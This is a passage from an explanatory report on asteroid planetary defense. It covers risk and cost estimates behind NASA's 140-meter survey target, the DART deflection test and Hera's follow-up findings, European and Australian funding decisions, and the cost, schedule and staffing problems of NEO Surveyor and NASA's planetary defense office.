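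The averages are not forecasts. About three-quarters of impacts would kill nobody, and the team expected a land impact to kill anyone only about once in 1,500 years. The largest number in the table, deaths from worldwide effects, is also very uncertain, because nobody knows how large an asteroid must be to ruin harvests around the world. When the team moved that threshold up or down by a factor of four in energy, these expected deaths ranged from 322 to 3,065 a year before any search. The total left after the 1 km survey ranged from 81 to 1,105.

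The tsunami figures count everyone living in the area that would flood, not deaths. Most of these people could escape with some warning. The team thought deaths might be about a tenth as many, and used the larger number as a stand-in for property damage.

In 2010 the National Academies committee estimated the remaining risk at 91 deaths a year, down from more than 1,000. It assumed that astronomers had found 85% of the kilometer-sized objects. It also used newer estimates of fewer mid-sized asteroids and less harm from tsunamis, though it cautioned that the tsunami revision might not be justified. On these figures, the few large asteroids not yet found posed about as much risk as all the smaller ones together.

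For comparison, the committee listed 3 to 7 deaths a year from sharks, 36,000 from earthquakes and about a million from malaria. Asteroids are the only hazard on that list that could kill a billion people in a day, so an average doesn't capture everything people care about. Still, this argument for funding the search gets weaker as the search succeeds.

### Where the 140-meter line came from

The 140-meter threshold came from the risk calculation. Stokes's team decided that the next search should remove 90% of the risk from asteroids smaller than 1 km, and found that cataloging 90% of those larger than 140 meters would achieve this. The result hardly changed when the team used its lowest or highest damage estimates.

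The team wanted future goals to state how much risk to remove. Congress instead wrote a size and a percentage into the 2005 law, which made progress easier to check but tied NASA to assumptions that were already changing by 2010. The team counted only "potentially hazardous" asteroids, whose orbits come within 7.5 million km of the Earth's. These make up about a fifth of all near-Earth objects. Under the law, the rest also count toward NASA's 90%, even though they cannot hit us until their orbits change over thousands of years.

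The 140-meter target is a reasonable measure of protection from asteroids of that size but a poor measure of overall protection, because it leaves out some real dangers. 2024 YR4, which caused the alarm in 2025, is only about 60 meters across. In one simulation described by the National Academies, more than a tenth of the 50-meter objects due to hit within 50 years would do so before anyone discovered them. No catalog can cover comets from the outer solar system, because astronomers usually discover them only months or a few years before they arrive. These comets made up about 1% of the original risk, but they may be most of what is left after a successful 140-meter search.

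### What the search was worth

Stokes's team also compared costs and benefits. It valued each death avoided at $1.6 million, an American estimate scaled down to average world income, and added $98,000 per person for property and lost economic output. Systems able to meet the 140-meter goal within 20 years would cost between $236 million and $397 million. In the team's main estimate, every system it considered paid for itself in its first year of operation.

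This result depends on two generous assumptions. First, the team counted a threatening asteroid as harmless once astronomers had found it, reasoning that governments would have years or decades to deflect it, although nobody had deflected an asteroid by 2003. Second, the team used its own estimate of about 300 deaths a year. With the committee's later figure of 91, the deaths avoided would be worth at most $146 million a year, and a $397 million system would take almost three years to pay for itself even if it removed all the risk on its first day.

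The case for a faster and more expensive search was also weaker than the case for a cheap one. Multiplying the team's rates of return by its costs gives the total benefit of each system:

| System | Cost | Benefit after 10 years | Benefit after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-meter telescope in Hawaii | $32 million | $4.1 billion | $33 billion |
| 2-meter space telescope near the orbit of Venus | $374 million | $4.4 billion | $47 billion |

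The space telescope was one of the few systems that could meet the goal within ten years. It cost $342 million more than the telescope in Hawaii and brought only about $300 million in extra benefits over those ten years. Over a century, the extra benefits came to almost $14 billion, because a catalog remains useful after the search ends. So the choice depended on how much weight Congress gave to people alive several decades later.

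The team's cost estimates were also far too low. NEO Surveyor alone is now expected to cost $1.6 billion, more than twice the team's highest estimate after adjusting for inflation. It is an infrared telescope, a type the team had ruled out because the necessary cooling equipment was not ready for use in space.

The budget record suggests that Congress was not paying to reduce expected deaths. By the end of FY2009, NASA had spent roughly $50 million on the search, with some help from the Air Force, and the search had removed most of the statistical risk. NASA has spent more than $1 billion on planetary defense since then.

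### What the targets did for the budget

The program could have ended with its first target. The Spaceguard Survey was due to end in 2008, and in 2003 NASA had not decided whether to continue after that, according to the announcement republished by Universe Today. NASA had asked for Stokes's study because the survey was going well, according to the agency's *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization of NEOs* (2017). By the 2008 deadline, the 140-meter target had been law for three years, so the program already had a new goal.

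The new job brought no money for five years, which is an obvious objection. Congress could have known roughly what the work would cost, because Stokes's team had published an estimate two years before Congress ordered it. Even the most expensive system would have cost about $26 million a year over the 15 years to the 2020 deadline, several times what the search was getting.

The first target may even have helped keep spending low. Astronomers were getting close to finding 90% of the large asteroids on a few million dollars a year, so NASA had no serious failure it could use to justify a bigger budget. A target gives an agency an argument for more money only if the agency can't meet it with the money it has. The 140-meter target gave NASA that argument, but somebody still had to make the case for funding.

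The National Academies committee did so in its 2010 study. *Defending Planet Earth from Asteroid and Comet Strikes* (2010), a news report on the study, gives its conclusion as a simple condition: NASA could not meet the 140-meter requirement unless Congress paid for it. The committee also described what NASA could do with three larger budgets:

- **$10 million a year:** Continue the existing surveys and do some research on deflection, but fall short of the 140-meter target.
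- **$50 million a year:** Add a better search from the ground, or a small part in another country's deflection mission.
- **$250 million a year for ten years:** Finish the search sooner and test a deflection in space.

The planetary defense budget reached $50 million in FY2016 and passed $250 million by FY2026, although by then a dollar bought only about two-thirds of what it had in 2010. The committee doesn't deserve all the credit, since the first increases also coincided with plans to send astronauts to an asteroid. But it could estimate what success would cost only because Congress had defined success as a number. If the law had only told NASA to "improve detection", the agency could have complied by adding almost any new camera.

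Missing the deadline also did the program more good than harm. Congress had set no penalty for missing the 2020 deadline, and two years later it told NASA to prioritize the telescope that would finish the search. Other programs may find this hard to repeat. Legislators could see that NASA had missed the target for lack of money, because two expert panels had estimated the search's cost years in advance. Without those estimates, finding 45% of the asteroids instead of 90% might have looked like incompetence.

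## The deflection test: DART and Hera

Finding an asteroid on course to hit the Earth does little good unless someone can move it. NASA made the first attempt to move an asteroid on September 26, 2022, when its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft hit the small asteroid Dimorphos at 6.1 km per second. DART was a kinetic impactor, which means it changed the asteroid's path only by hitting it, without explosives.

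Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’* gives DART's cost as $330 million. This is about a fifth of the expected cost of NEO Surveyor, but more than NASA spent on the asteroid search from 1998 to 2016.

### Why NASA chose a moonlet

Dimorphos is about 150 meters across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, which is more than 700 meters across. Neither threatened Earth. Before the impact, Dimorphos circled Didymos every 11 hours and 55 minutes at about 18 cm per second, according to ESA's *First light*. Sky at Night Magazine's *Hera* explains that this slow orbit made a measurable deflection easy to achieve.

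An asteroid without a companion typically orbits the Sun at tens of kilometers per second. An impact like DART's would change that speed by a few millimeters per second, or about one part in ten million, and astronomers might need years to detect the difference. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos, so slowly that a change of 2.7 mm per second is 1.5% of its orbital speed.

When Dimorphos slows down, it falls into a smaller orbit around Didymos and completes each lap sooner. The percentage drop in its orbital period is about three times the percentage drop in its speed, so a 1.5% loss of speed shortens the period by about 4.5%, or a little over half an hour.

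Telescopes on Earth could time this orbit even though they could not see Dimorphos separately. The pair's brightness drops slightly whenever one asteroid passes through the other's shadow, and the time between these eclipses gives the period. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) points out that NASA therefore needed only one spacecraft, and that the pair was easy to reach and already well studied. Astronomers had discovered Dimorphos in 2003, and by 2022 they knew its period to within half a second.

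In March 2026, NASA announced that the impact had also changed the pair's orbit around the Sun, according to Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid*. The change was tiny because Didymos has more than 100 times the volume of Dimorphos. Some news reports mistakenly apply the 33-minute result to the orbit around the Sun.

### The impact and the measurement

DART launched in November 2021. Its onboard navigation system took over about four hours before the impact, because steering from Earth would have been too slow at the end. *Successful Kinetic Impact into an Asteroid for Planetary Defense* (2023) describes how the spacecraft had to tell the two asteroids apart and aim for Dimorphos, the smaller and dimmer one. The spacecraft hit within 25 meters of the asteroid's center. NASA had chosen a head-on collision to slow Dimorphos as much as possible.

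NASA had defined success in advance as a change of at least 73 seconds in the orbital period. Radar gave the first estimate about 12 hours after the impact, a change of 36 minutes, plus or minus 15 minutes. The eclipses were harder to see because sunlight reflecting off the debris hid the small drops in brightness. Based on models, astronomers had thought they might have to wait several days to see an eclipse, but they saw one after about 29 hours.

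Over the next two weeks, Thomas and colleagues analyzed the observations in two ways, once using only the brightness measurements and once adding radar and pictures from DART's camera. Both analyses showed that the orbital period had fallen by 33 minutes, give or take one minute, to about 11 hours and 22 minutes. Dimorphos now completes one extra orbit roughly every ten days.

The result was 27 times NASA's threshold, but the threshold was low. A 2018 calculation had predicted a change of about seven minutes, almost six times the threshold, even if DART stuck to the asteroid and knocked no debris loose. The threshold mainly tested whether the spacecraft could hit its target and whether astronomers could detect the change. A stricter test would have required a result close to a forecast, but the forecasts varied widely. Thomas and colleagues note that some simulations predicted a change of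 more than 40 minutes.

### How debris adds to the push

The forecasts varied because the impact threw rock and dust off the asteroid, roughly back toward where the spacecraft had come from. This debris pushed Dimorphos the other way, much as exhaust pushes a rocket. Researchers describe the effect with the momentum enhancement factor, β, which is the momentum the asteroid gains divided by the momentum the spacecraft brought. A β of 1 means the debris added nothing, and a β of 2 means it added as much momentum as the spacecraft did.

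When the spacecraft and debris both travel nearly along the asteroid's orbit, the change in its speed is approximately

Δv ≈ β × m × v / M

where m is the mass of the spacecraft, v its speed relative to the asteroid, and M the asteroid's mass. DART had a mass of about 580 kg and hit at 6,100 meters per second, so it brought about 3.5 million kg·m/s of momentum. With a β of 3.6, the asteroid gained about 12.7 million. Dividing that by a commonly quoted mass of 4.3 billion kg gives a change in speed of about 3 mm per second.

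The measured figure is slightly lower. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* (Cheng, Agrusa and colleagues, 2023) puts the loss of speed along the orbit at 2.7 mm per second, give or take 0.1. Most of the difference comes from the mass. The size and density behind the paper's β of 3.6 imply a mass of about 4.5 billion kg, which lowers our result to 2.8 mm per second. A little more comes from the fact that neither the spacecraft nor the debris moved exactly along the orbit.

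This agreement doesn't independently confirm β, because Cheng and colleagues calculated β from the measured change in speed. They ran 100,000 simulations with slightly different shapes, orbits and debris directions. For each one, they found the change in speed that would produce the new orbital period, then calculated the β needed for that change.

### Why the assumed density matters

To calculate β this way, researchers need the mass of Dimorphos, which nobody had measured. DART's pictures showed the asteroid's size but not how much empty space it had inside, so researchers had to assume its density. A heavier asteroid needs more momentum to slow down by the same amount, so a higher assumed density means a higher β. The masses below are based on the dimensions Cheng and colleagues used.

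| Assumed density (kg per cubic meter) | Mass | β | Push from debris, compared with DART's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 2.8 billion kg | 2.2 | 1.2 times |
| 2,400 | 4.5 billion kg | 3.6 | 2.6 times |
| 3,300 | 6.2 billion kg | 4.9 | 3.9 times |

The middle row uses Didymos's density for Dimorphos. That is a reasonable guess, but similar asteroids vary in density. Itokawa, which a Japanese spacecraft visited in 2005, has a density of about 1,900 kg per cubic meter. If Dimorphos were as dense as Itokawa, β would be about 2.8.

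At every density in the table, the debris probably pushed harder than the spacecraft did. That extra push would make a large difference if a lone asteroid with the mass of Dimorphos were heading for the Earth. A push of 2.7 mm per second along the asteroid's path would shift it by about 250 km per year, so a spacecraft like DART would have to hit it about 25 years in advance to move it by the Earth's radius. Without the debris, the spacecraft would have to hit it about 90 years in advance.

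NASA could send a heavier spacecraft, or several, but planners would need to know roughly what β to expect before deciding how many to build. Cheng and colleagues write that if β turns out to be above 2 for many types of asteroid, a spacecraft of a given size could deflect larger asteroids or work with less warning.

### What Hera found

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft arrived in late 2026 to measure the asteroid's mass and examine the damage. ESA presented its first close pictures on November 25 in *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026). The details below come from IT-Online's reprint, *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026).

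DART flattened one side of Dimorphos, leaving a stadium-sized crater that spans the asteroid's full width. The boulder fields elsewhere look the same as in the pictures DART took before impact. Patrick Michel, Hera's lead scientist, said researchers had debated whether the impact had left a crater, changed the asteroid's shape or left it the same, and that all three turned out to be true.

ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* described a 2024 simulation in which the crater probably grew until it reshaped the whole asteroid, so Hera would find a blunted side but no crater. The simulation was right about the blunted side, but Dimorphos also has a crater, and the rest of its surface shows no major change. A simulation may therefore get the change in orbit right but be wrong about what happened to the asteroid, which matters because researchers also use impact simulations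 to plan deflections.

Dimorphos is also tumbling, though before the impact it almost certainly kept one face toward Didymos, as the Moon does with the Earth. Hera also found hundreds of boulders, each a few meters across, orbiting the pair. The Hubble Space Telescope had already seen some boulders after the impact. These had probably been lying on the surface rather than being broken off by DART, and ESA/Hubble reports an estimate that the impact shook loose about 2% of the boulders there. Hera's team will have to account for the orbiting boulders as the spacecraft moves closer.

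Hera's pictures are still fairly coarse. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026) reports that images taken on November 3 from about 32 km away have a resolution of roughly 3 meters per pixel. ESA plans to bring Hera to about 13 km away in December and to release two shoebox-sized satellites in January 2027.

One of them, Juventas, will use radar to look inside Dimorphos, which nobody has done with an asteroid before. The radar should help show whether Dimorphos is loose rubble throughout or has large solid blocks inside. Juventas will later try to land and measure the asteroid's gravity. The other satellite, Milani, will study what the surface and surrounding dust are made of.

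Measuring Dimorphos's mass should give a much narrower range for β. *Physical properties of asteroid Dimorphos as derived from the DART impact* (2024) gave early 2027 as the expected date for Hera's measurement. A mass near 2.8 billion kg would put β close to 2, and one near 6 billion kg would put it close to 5. Cheng and colleagues left reshaping and lost material out of their calculation because they expected both to have only a small effect on the orbital period. Hera's measurements of the crater will let researchers check that assumption.

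### What one impact cannot prove

DART showed that a spacecraft can find and hit a small asteroid at high speed and noticeably change its orbit. But even with a precise value of β for Dimorphos (the ratio of the asteroid's momentum change to the spacecraft's momentum), planners would not know what β to expect from another asteroid.

Dimorphos seems to be a rubble pile, rocks and dirt barely held together by weak gravity. *NASA's DART mission hammered its target asteroid into a new shape* reports that separate research groups inferred this from how the impact changed the asteroid's shape. Weak gravity and loose material let an impact throw off debris easily, so *Ejecta fate and deposition in the Didymos-Dimorphos system after the DART impact* (2026) cautions that the high β may reflect the properties of this particular asteroid. A stronger or more porous asteroid might throw off less debris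 and get a weaker push.

Before the test, laboratory experiments and simulations had put β anywhere from about 1 to 6. The DART result falls inside that range but doesn't narrow it for other asteroids. Different combinations of strength, friction and empty space can produce the same β, so researchers also need to study the crater and the debris to work out what an asteroid is like.

The direction of the push is also uncertain. The best estimate is that the debris from Dimorphos flew back at an angle of about 11 degrees to DART's path. With years of warning, an error like that matters little if the push is strong enough. It would matter more if the asteroid had to miss a particular region of space where gravity could bring it back to Earth later.

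An asteroid's size is a simpler limit, and DART did not test a much larger asteroid or one that an impact could break apart. An asteroid 1 km across with the same density as Dimorphos has roughly 300 times its mass, so the same impact would change its speed by only about a hundredth of a millimeter per second. A powerful impact could break a small, loose asteroid into pieces, some of which might still hit the Earth.

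NASA also had years to prepare. It knew the target's orbit very well, chose a convenient launch date and had no impending impact to prevent. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a government could build and launch a kinetic impactor quickly after a warning.

### Whether success brought money

Building DART raised the planetary defense budget well before anyone knew whether the mission would work. That increase covered the cost of DART itself, so it isn't evidence that the mission's success leads anyone to fund other projects.

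Congress passed the first budget that could show such an effect, for FY2023, in late December 2022, three months after the impact. Congress gave NEO Surveyor about half of what NASA had expected to need, and the whole program received less than it had in FY2019.

NASA approved the telescope's construction two months after the impact. It had already decided to develop the telescope in 2019, so the approval wasn't necessarily a reward for DART's success.

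Funding was much higher by FY2026, but NEO Surveyor was then in its most expensive years and would have needed the money even if DART had failed. If DART's success had created new demand for deflection, we would expect Congress or the White House to have funded another deflection mission, but as of 2025 NASA had none planned.

Public support didn't rise either, as the Pew polls from before and after the impact showed.

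DART may still have helped. Finding asteroids is more useful if governments can deflect them, so the test strengthened the case for NEO Surveyor even if no budget document credits it. Its effect on funding could also be slow, as it was with the 2005 search mandate. And if DART had missed, the whole program might have been easier to cut, in which case success protected funding without increasing it.

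### Europe's three decisions

Europe is a second case, with one refusal and two approvals. ESA's member countries choose how much to contribute to missions like these, and ESA spends most of each country's contribution on work by that country's companies and institutes. A mission can go unfunded because too few countries sign up, even if none opposes it.

ESA originally planned to send a spacecraft called the Asteroid Impact Mission (AIM) to Didymos ahead of DART. It would have studied Dimorphos before the collision and recorded the impact. AIM would have cost about €250 million, but ministers meeting in Lucerne in December 2016 did not contribute enough to build it.

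Money was the main obstacle. At the same meeting, ESA needed more than €400 million extra for ExoMars, its delayed Mars rover project, and ministers also agreed to keep funding the International Space Station. AIM's other weakness was that NASA had not yet formally proposed DART, so European governments would have been paying to observe an impact that might never take place.

AIM could have measured the mass of Dimorphos before the impact. Because of the refusal, scientists lacked that measurement, and the uncertainty over β has lasted more than four years. A small Italian satellite that traveled with DART photographed the debris as it flew past about three minutes after the collision, but it could not measure the mass.

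In November 2019, ministers meeting in Seville approved Hera. It would do much of AIM's work but arrive after the impact, so ESA no longer had to launch before DART reached its target. By then NASA was well into building DART, which made the European half of the experiment much more valuable. ESA said Hera was meant to turn a single test into a technique that people could understand and repeat.

Industry also had a strong interest in Hera. Germany contributed about €130 million, or 37% of the mission's funding, according to Military Aerospace. The German company OHB built the spacecraft in Bremen, and other German firms supplied its cameras, an antenna and a laser instrument. Maryland's laboratory probably played a similar part in DART's funding, though ESA's rules make the link between contributions and contracts much more open.

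Ministers approved Hera almost three years before DART hit Dimorphos, so they were responding at most to NASA's commitment to the test, not to its success.

The third decision came after the impact, in November 2025, when ministers meeting in Bremen funded Ramses, a spacecraft that will accompany Apophis as it passes Earth on April 13, 2029. ESA is building it with JAXA, the Japanese space agency. According to IT-Online, ESA wants to see whether Earth's gravity changes the asteroid's rotation, surface or interior, which would show how such an object responds to stress.

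DART's success may have made this easier to approve, but several other things had also changed since 2019. Hera was already on its way, so ESA had a recent design and an experienced team to build on. The 2024 YR4 alarm had been in the news that year. Most importantly, ministers could not put off the decision until their next meeting without missing the Apophis flyby.

NASA had carried out DART and had the same date to work toward, but it could not afford a new mission to Apophis, which suggests that a successful test was not enough to secure funding.

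## Low cost: what it protected and what it prevented

NASA could not find the money for a new mission to Apophis, but nobody ever took away the few million dollars a year it spent looking for asteroids. One explanation is that the search, which cost $3.7 million in FY2009, was too cheap to be worth cutting. Ending it would have given an official who had to save $500 million less than 1% of that amount, and the official would then have had to explain to Congress why NASA had stopped looking for dangerous asteroids.

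Low cost may not protect a program, because a cheap program also employs few people and ending it may cause very little trouble. It also matters whose budget the money comes from. The asteroid search cost almost nothing by NASA's standards, but it was a noticeable expense for the grant program that paid for most of it in the 1990s.

### Telescopes that others had paid for

NASA kept the search cheap by buying very little equipment. Every year it invites research proposals, and a university that already has a telescope can request money for the salaries and upgrades it needs to look for asteroids. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the first telescope of the University of Arizona's Catalina Sky Survey dates to 1962. The survey adapted it in 1999 to search for near-Earth objects, and by 2005 was the most productive survey in the world.

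The survey it overtook, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's Lincoln Near-Earth Asteroid Research (LINEAR), used military equipment. The Air Force had developed telescopes about 1 meter across to track satellites from New Mexico, and the laboratory had built fast, sensitive electronic detectors for them. A satellite in a high orbit and an asteroid both look like faint points moving against the stars, so the same equipment could find either. LINEAR began regular searches in 1998 under Grant Stokes, and for several years it found more near-Earth asteroids than all other surveys combined. Stokes's team later estimated for NASA that a new 1-meter search telescope in Hawaii would cost $32 million, about eight years of NASA's search budget at the time.

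NASA also reused a spacecraft, the WISE telescope, which it had launched in December 2009 to look for dim stars and faint galaxies in infrared light. That work ended in February 2011. In late 2013 NASA brought the telescope out of hibernation and renamed it NEOWISE. Over almost eleven years, it discovered 215 near-Earth objects and took infrared measurements of more than 3,000.

That is about 20 discoveries a year, which is few for a space telescope, but WISE was not designed to hunt for asteroids. Telescopes on the ground have found 97% of the known near-Earth objects at least 140 meters across. NASA also had to shut NEOWISE down in August 2024 because its orbit was no longer suitable, and the replacement will launch at least three years later.

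### Two cheap searches that closed

Australian astronomers had an even cheaper method. The UK Schmidt Telescope in New South Wales photographed the sky for many kinds of research. From 1990, Steel, McNaught and colleagues checked every one of these photographs for the trails that fast-moving asteroids leave (*Searching for Near-Earth Asteroids with the UK Schmidt Telescope at the AAO*, 1995). When they found a likely asteroid, they photographed it again to work out its orbit, using either the same telescope or a smaller one, the Uppsala Schmidt. Other astronomers needed the original photographs anyway, so the search added little expense beyond a few people's time.

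SpaceNews' *OPEN LETTER to the Australian Federal Government from International Scientists* credits the team with finding about a third of the threatening asteroids discovered in those years. But the Australian government canceled the project in 1996, according to SpaceRef's *Spaceguard*. Both accounts come from people who wanted Australia to start searching again and so had reason to praise the old program.

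It is unclear why the government canceled the search by Steel's team. A new government had taken office that March and was cutting public spending, which may explain the timing. The saving was almost certainly small. SpaceRef puts the cost of running a major search at about $600,000 a year, and Steel's team probably needed less because it did not have to pay for most of its photographs.

The second Australian search, the Siding Spring Survey, began in 2004 with the refurbished Uppsala telescope, according to Astronomy Now's *Search for near-Earth asteroids heads south* (2004). NASA paid for the survey, and the University of Arizona and the Australian National University ran it together as Catalina's southern counterpart. It was the only asteroid survey in the Southern Hemisphere. Spaceguard Centre's *Funding Black Hole Means our Asteroid Sentinel may Abandon Crucial Work* says it had found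 412 near-Earth objects, including 80 potentially hazardous ones, by the time its funding was in doubt.

Darling, in *Siding Spring Survey*, dates the loss of funding to October 2011. The Australian National University then kept the survey going with temporary money. Harvey Butcher, who ran the university's astronomy school, said there was "no clear channel of finance" for it, according to The Register's *Oz asteroid-hunt at risk as NASA cuts funding* (2012). The survey needed money only for a handful of salaries and some inexpensive running costs. The temporary money ran out in July 2013, five months after the Chelyabinsk explosion.

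The Register describes the cut as NASA's decision, while Darling says the Catalina survey made it. Both may be right, since NASA's money reached Australia through Catalina. The exchange rate probably contributed, because the Australian dollar rose from about 75 US cents in 2004 to roughly one US dollar in 2011. Australian salaries paid from the American grant therefore cost about a third more in US dollars.

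NASA's asteroid program was growing fast when the Siding Spring Survey lost its funding. The program's budget rose from $7.8 million in FY2011 to $20.4 million in FY2012, which began the same month the survey's funding ended. Congress had not yet passed the FY2012 budget when Catalina stopped paying for the survey, but NASA had almost two more years to rescue it before it closed. The survey was productive, and paying a few salaries would have taken only a few percent of the new money.

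### What NASA's program had that these lacked

When the Australian search ended in 1996, the United States had several separate searches and more than one source of money. Private donors paid most of the cost of Spacewatch, the Air Force was helping the MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and members of Congress had been asking for a national survey since 1990. Steel's team had one main funder, and its search ended when that funder withdrew. The most obvious difference between the two countries is the legal target Congress later gave NASA, but it can't explain why the American searches survived 1996 because it didn't exist yet.

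Australia could also rely on other countries to find asteroids. Its government could stop paying for a search and still get much of the benefit from discoveries made elsewhere, such as in Arizona. Australia did lose some protection, because northern telescopes cannot see the whole southern sky. The United States, however, had no larger program to rely on.

By 2011 NASA's program also had the 2005 law and an experienced manager at headquarters, but neither protected any particular telescope. The law requires NASA to find 90% of the objects without specifying where the telescopes must be, so NASA could let the Siding Spring Survey close and still work toward the same target. NASA now pays for search telescopes in Chile and South Africa, and the one in Chile discovered 2024 YR4.

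Low cost therefore protects a whole program better than its parts. NASA headquarters gains almost nothing by ending a $4 million search, but a university research group can gain a lot by dropping one distant telescope. Low cost doesn't reliably protect spacecraft either, since the White House twice tried to end the OSIRIS-APEX mission to save about $20 million a year.

### When the search became expensive

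NASA took over the telescope that became NEO Surveyor as a planetary defense mission in 2019, after it had lost three scientific competitions, and reworked its design in 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General gives NASA's estimates at two formal reviews:

| Review | Design and construction | Total cost | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021, before preliminary design | $640 million | $896–991 million | February to June 2026 |
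| November 2022, before final design and construction | $1,362 million | $1,595 million | No later than June 2028 |

Planetary defense had become expensive enough to be worth cutting. In FY2021, NASA gave the project less than it had requested. In FY2023, the project received about half of the $174.2 million the agency had expected it to need, a shortfall of $84.2 million. Ending NASA's entire ground-based search that year would have saved only about half that amount.

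A funding shortfall in one year can increase the total cost of a spacecraft, because NASA has to pay many of the same engineers for longer while suppliers raise their prices. In FY2023 the NEO Surveyor project concentrated on the instrument, which carried the most technical risk, and put off work on the rest of the spacecraft. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which manages the project, then had to renegotiate two large contracts, one with the Space Dynamics Laboratory in Utah, which supplies parts of the instrument and tests it, and one with BAE Systems, which is building the spacecraft. The new terms added $136 million, more than NASA had held back in FY2023.

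Funding shortages clearly delayed the telescope's launch and raised its cost, but we can't tell how much of the extra $600 million to $700 million they caused. The auditors blame them for the rise in the total from about $1 billion to $1.6 billion, which is probably too simple. The 2021 figure was an early estimate, while the 2022 figure is a commitment to Congress, which NASA makes only when it knows the design much better. Early estimates for spacecraft often prove too low even with steady funding, and prices were also rising unusually fast in those years.

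The project then had little money to spare for surprises. A 2023 law capped most of the spending that Congress decides each year, and NASA headquarters set aside no reserve for NEO Surveyor until FY2025. By March 2025, the potential cost of the project's known risks exceeded its remaining reserve. Wildfires near Los Angeles that January had also disrupted several team members' lives and delayed work on the telescope. In May, NASA said it would bring forward reserves from later years. The auditors calculated that the mission was still likely to stay within $1.6 billion.

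As the telescope neared completion, its high cost began to protect it, which helps explain why the White House kept it in its FY2026 and FY2027 budget requests. The mission was most at risk earlier, when it was expensive enough to attract cuts but NASA had built little of it.

### NEO Surveyor in late 2026

NASA (2026) said in May that the telescope was in integration and testing, when engineers join the finished parts and check that they work together. Launch is due no earlier than September 2027. *NASA's Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* reports that news of the telescope being ahead of schedule was welcomed at a House hearing in 2025. The telescope was ahead of the June 2028 commitment, but a September 2027 launch would be 15 to 19 months later than NASA estimated in 2021.

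The spacecraft carries a single instrument, a telescope half a meter across that detects two infrared wavelengths. Its largest component, a sunshade 6 meters tall, reached BAE Systems in Colorado ahead of schedule in May 2026, according to NASA's *NEO Surveyor’s Sunshade Gets Inspected*. In late October NASA announced that engineers had finished installing and testing the shade's 864 solar cells.

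NEO Surveyor's sunshade lets the telescope look as close as 45 degrees to the Sun, where asteroids with Earth-like orbits are easier to find. The shade and the spacecraft's distance from the Earth also keep the telescope cold enough to work without coolant or a refrigerator, according to *小惑星を探す望遠鏡の巨大な日よけ NASA宇宙望遠鏡「NEOサーベイヤー」の組み立て進む* (2026), from the Japanese news site sorae.

SpaceX will launch the telescope on a Falcon 9 rocket. NASA expects the launch and related costs to total about $100 million, roughly what it spent on the whole asteroid search from 1998 to 2013.

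Staff losses are one remaining risk. NASA reduced its workforce by more than 20% in 2025, according to *NASA* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In July 2026, most of NASA's major projects were still within their cost and schedule targets, but the losses were affecting many of them.

NEO Surveyor will also share the Deep Space Network, the large antennas that NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, with other missions. It will need the network for about two hours roughly every day to send its data to Earth. Demand for the network sometimes exceeds its capacity by as much as 40%, and project managers worry that missions carrying astronauts to the Moon will take priority. The telescope can store about four days of observations, so a longer wait could mean losing data. The network's managers told the NASA Office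 of Inspector General that they did not expect a problem.

### Old telescopes and missing spare parts

The instruments that NASA uses to search for asteroids average more than 21 years old. Manufacturers no longer supply some spare parts for Pan-STARRS, a pair of telescopes in Hawaii. Many of the Catalina Sky Survey's staff may retire soon, and its grants are not set up to pay for training their successors.

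Discoveries of asteroids at least 140 meters across fell from almost 500 in 2014 to about 400 in 2024. Aging equipment may be part of the reason, but observatory managers told the auditors that the number also varies with the weather and with where the undiscovered asteroids are in their orbits. Inflation had eroded the search budget by then, which very likely left the equipment in worse condition.

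Relying on other people's telescopes also left nobody clearly responsible for replacing them. NASA does not build ground-based observatories, and the National Science Foundation does not build them for planetary defense. The Foundation owned the Arecibo radar, which collapsed in 2020. The auditors attribute the collapse to a lack of maintenance, inspection and repair. In 2023 NASA paid for a study of a new national radar that several agencies could share, but two years later none of the agencies had acted on it.

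The main remaining radar is at Goldstone, California. It belongs to the Deep Space Network and can examine only 40 to 60 near-Earth objects a year, because the network gives priority to spacecraft communications. NASA planned to take Goldstone's main antenna out of service for maintenance from 2026 to 2028. A smaller antenna can do some of the work, but it also needs repairs.

### An office with one full-time official

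The Planetary Defense Coordination Office has always been small. Since 2016 it has averaged the equivalent of 4.5 full-time employees, spread across seven or eight people who mostly worked part-time. In December 2024, acting officials held its two top jobs. By May 2025, its only full-time civil servant had one contractor to help.

NASA's planetary defense strategy contains 42 actions, and the NASA Office of Inspector General concluded that the planetary defense office had too few people to track them. Some other NASA offices did not know they had work to do under the strategy. For four of the strategy's eight goals, officials had little or no way to measure progress. The auditors contrasted such goals with the search target of 90% by 2020, which anyone could check.

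NASA managers described the office's small staff as a flexible team that avoids some of the procedures other programs must follow, and the office oversaw DART successfully. But those procedures also produce the plans and independent reviews that senior managers use to decide what to fund, so an office that skips them saves time and finds it harder to argue for funding.

NASA studied the problem twice in 2023 and acted on neither study. The first was the report that its policy staff never released, and in March 2025 NASA announced that it was closing their office. The Planetary Defense Coordination Office wrote the second. It asked for a higher rank for the office's head, a deputy and an executive officer, and proposed that different people handle relations with other agencies and with other countries. Staff discussed the study with senior managers in March 2024, but nothing had changed by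 January 2025.

### What NASA promised the auditors

NASA accepted five of the Inspector General's six recommendations in June 2025 and part of the sixth. It gave these deadlines:

- **March 31, 2026:** Decide how to organize the office, improve coordination within NASA, and review the telescope's access to the Deep Space Network.
- **November 30, 2026:** Support stable funding for NEO Surveyor, and work with the National Science Foundation on the future of the older telescopes.
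- **March 31, 2027:** Write a long-range roadmap for planetary defense.

Some of these promises are weak. NASA promised only to "explore options" for the older telescopes, as far as practical and if Congress provided the money. It fully accepted the recommendation on stable funding, but added that it also had to keep its science programs in balance.

It is unclear whether NASA met the March 2026 deadline, and the agency's reorganization that year may already have made any new structure for the office outdated. The 2014 audit helped bring about the coordination office, but the auditors found in 2025 that the staffing problem it had described largely remained.

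### Survival without growth

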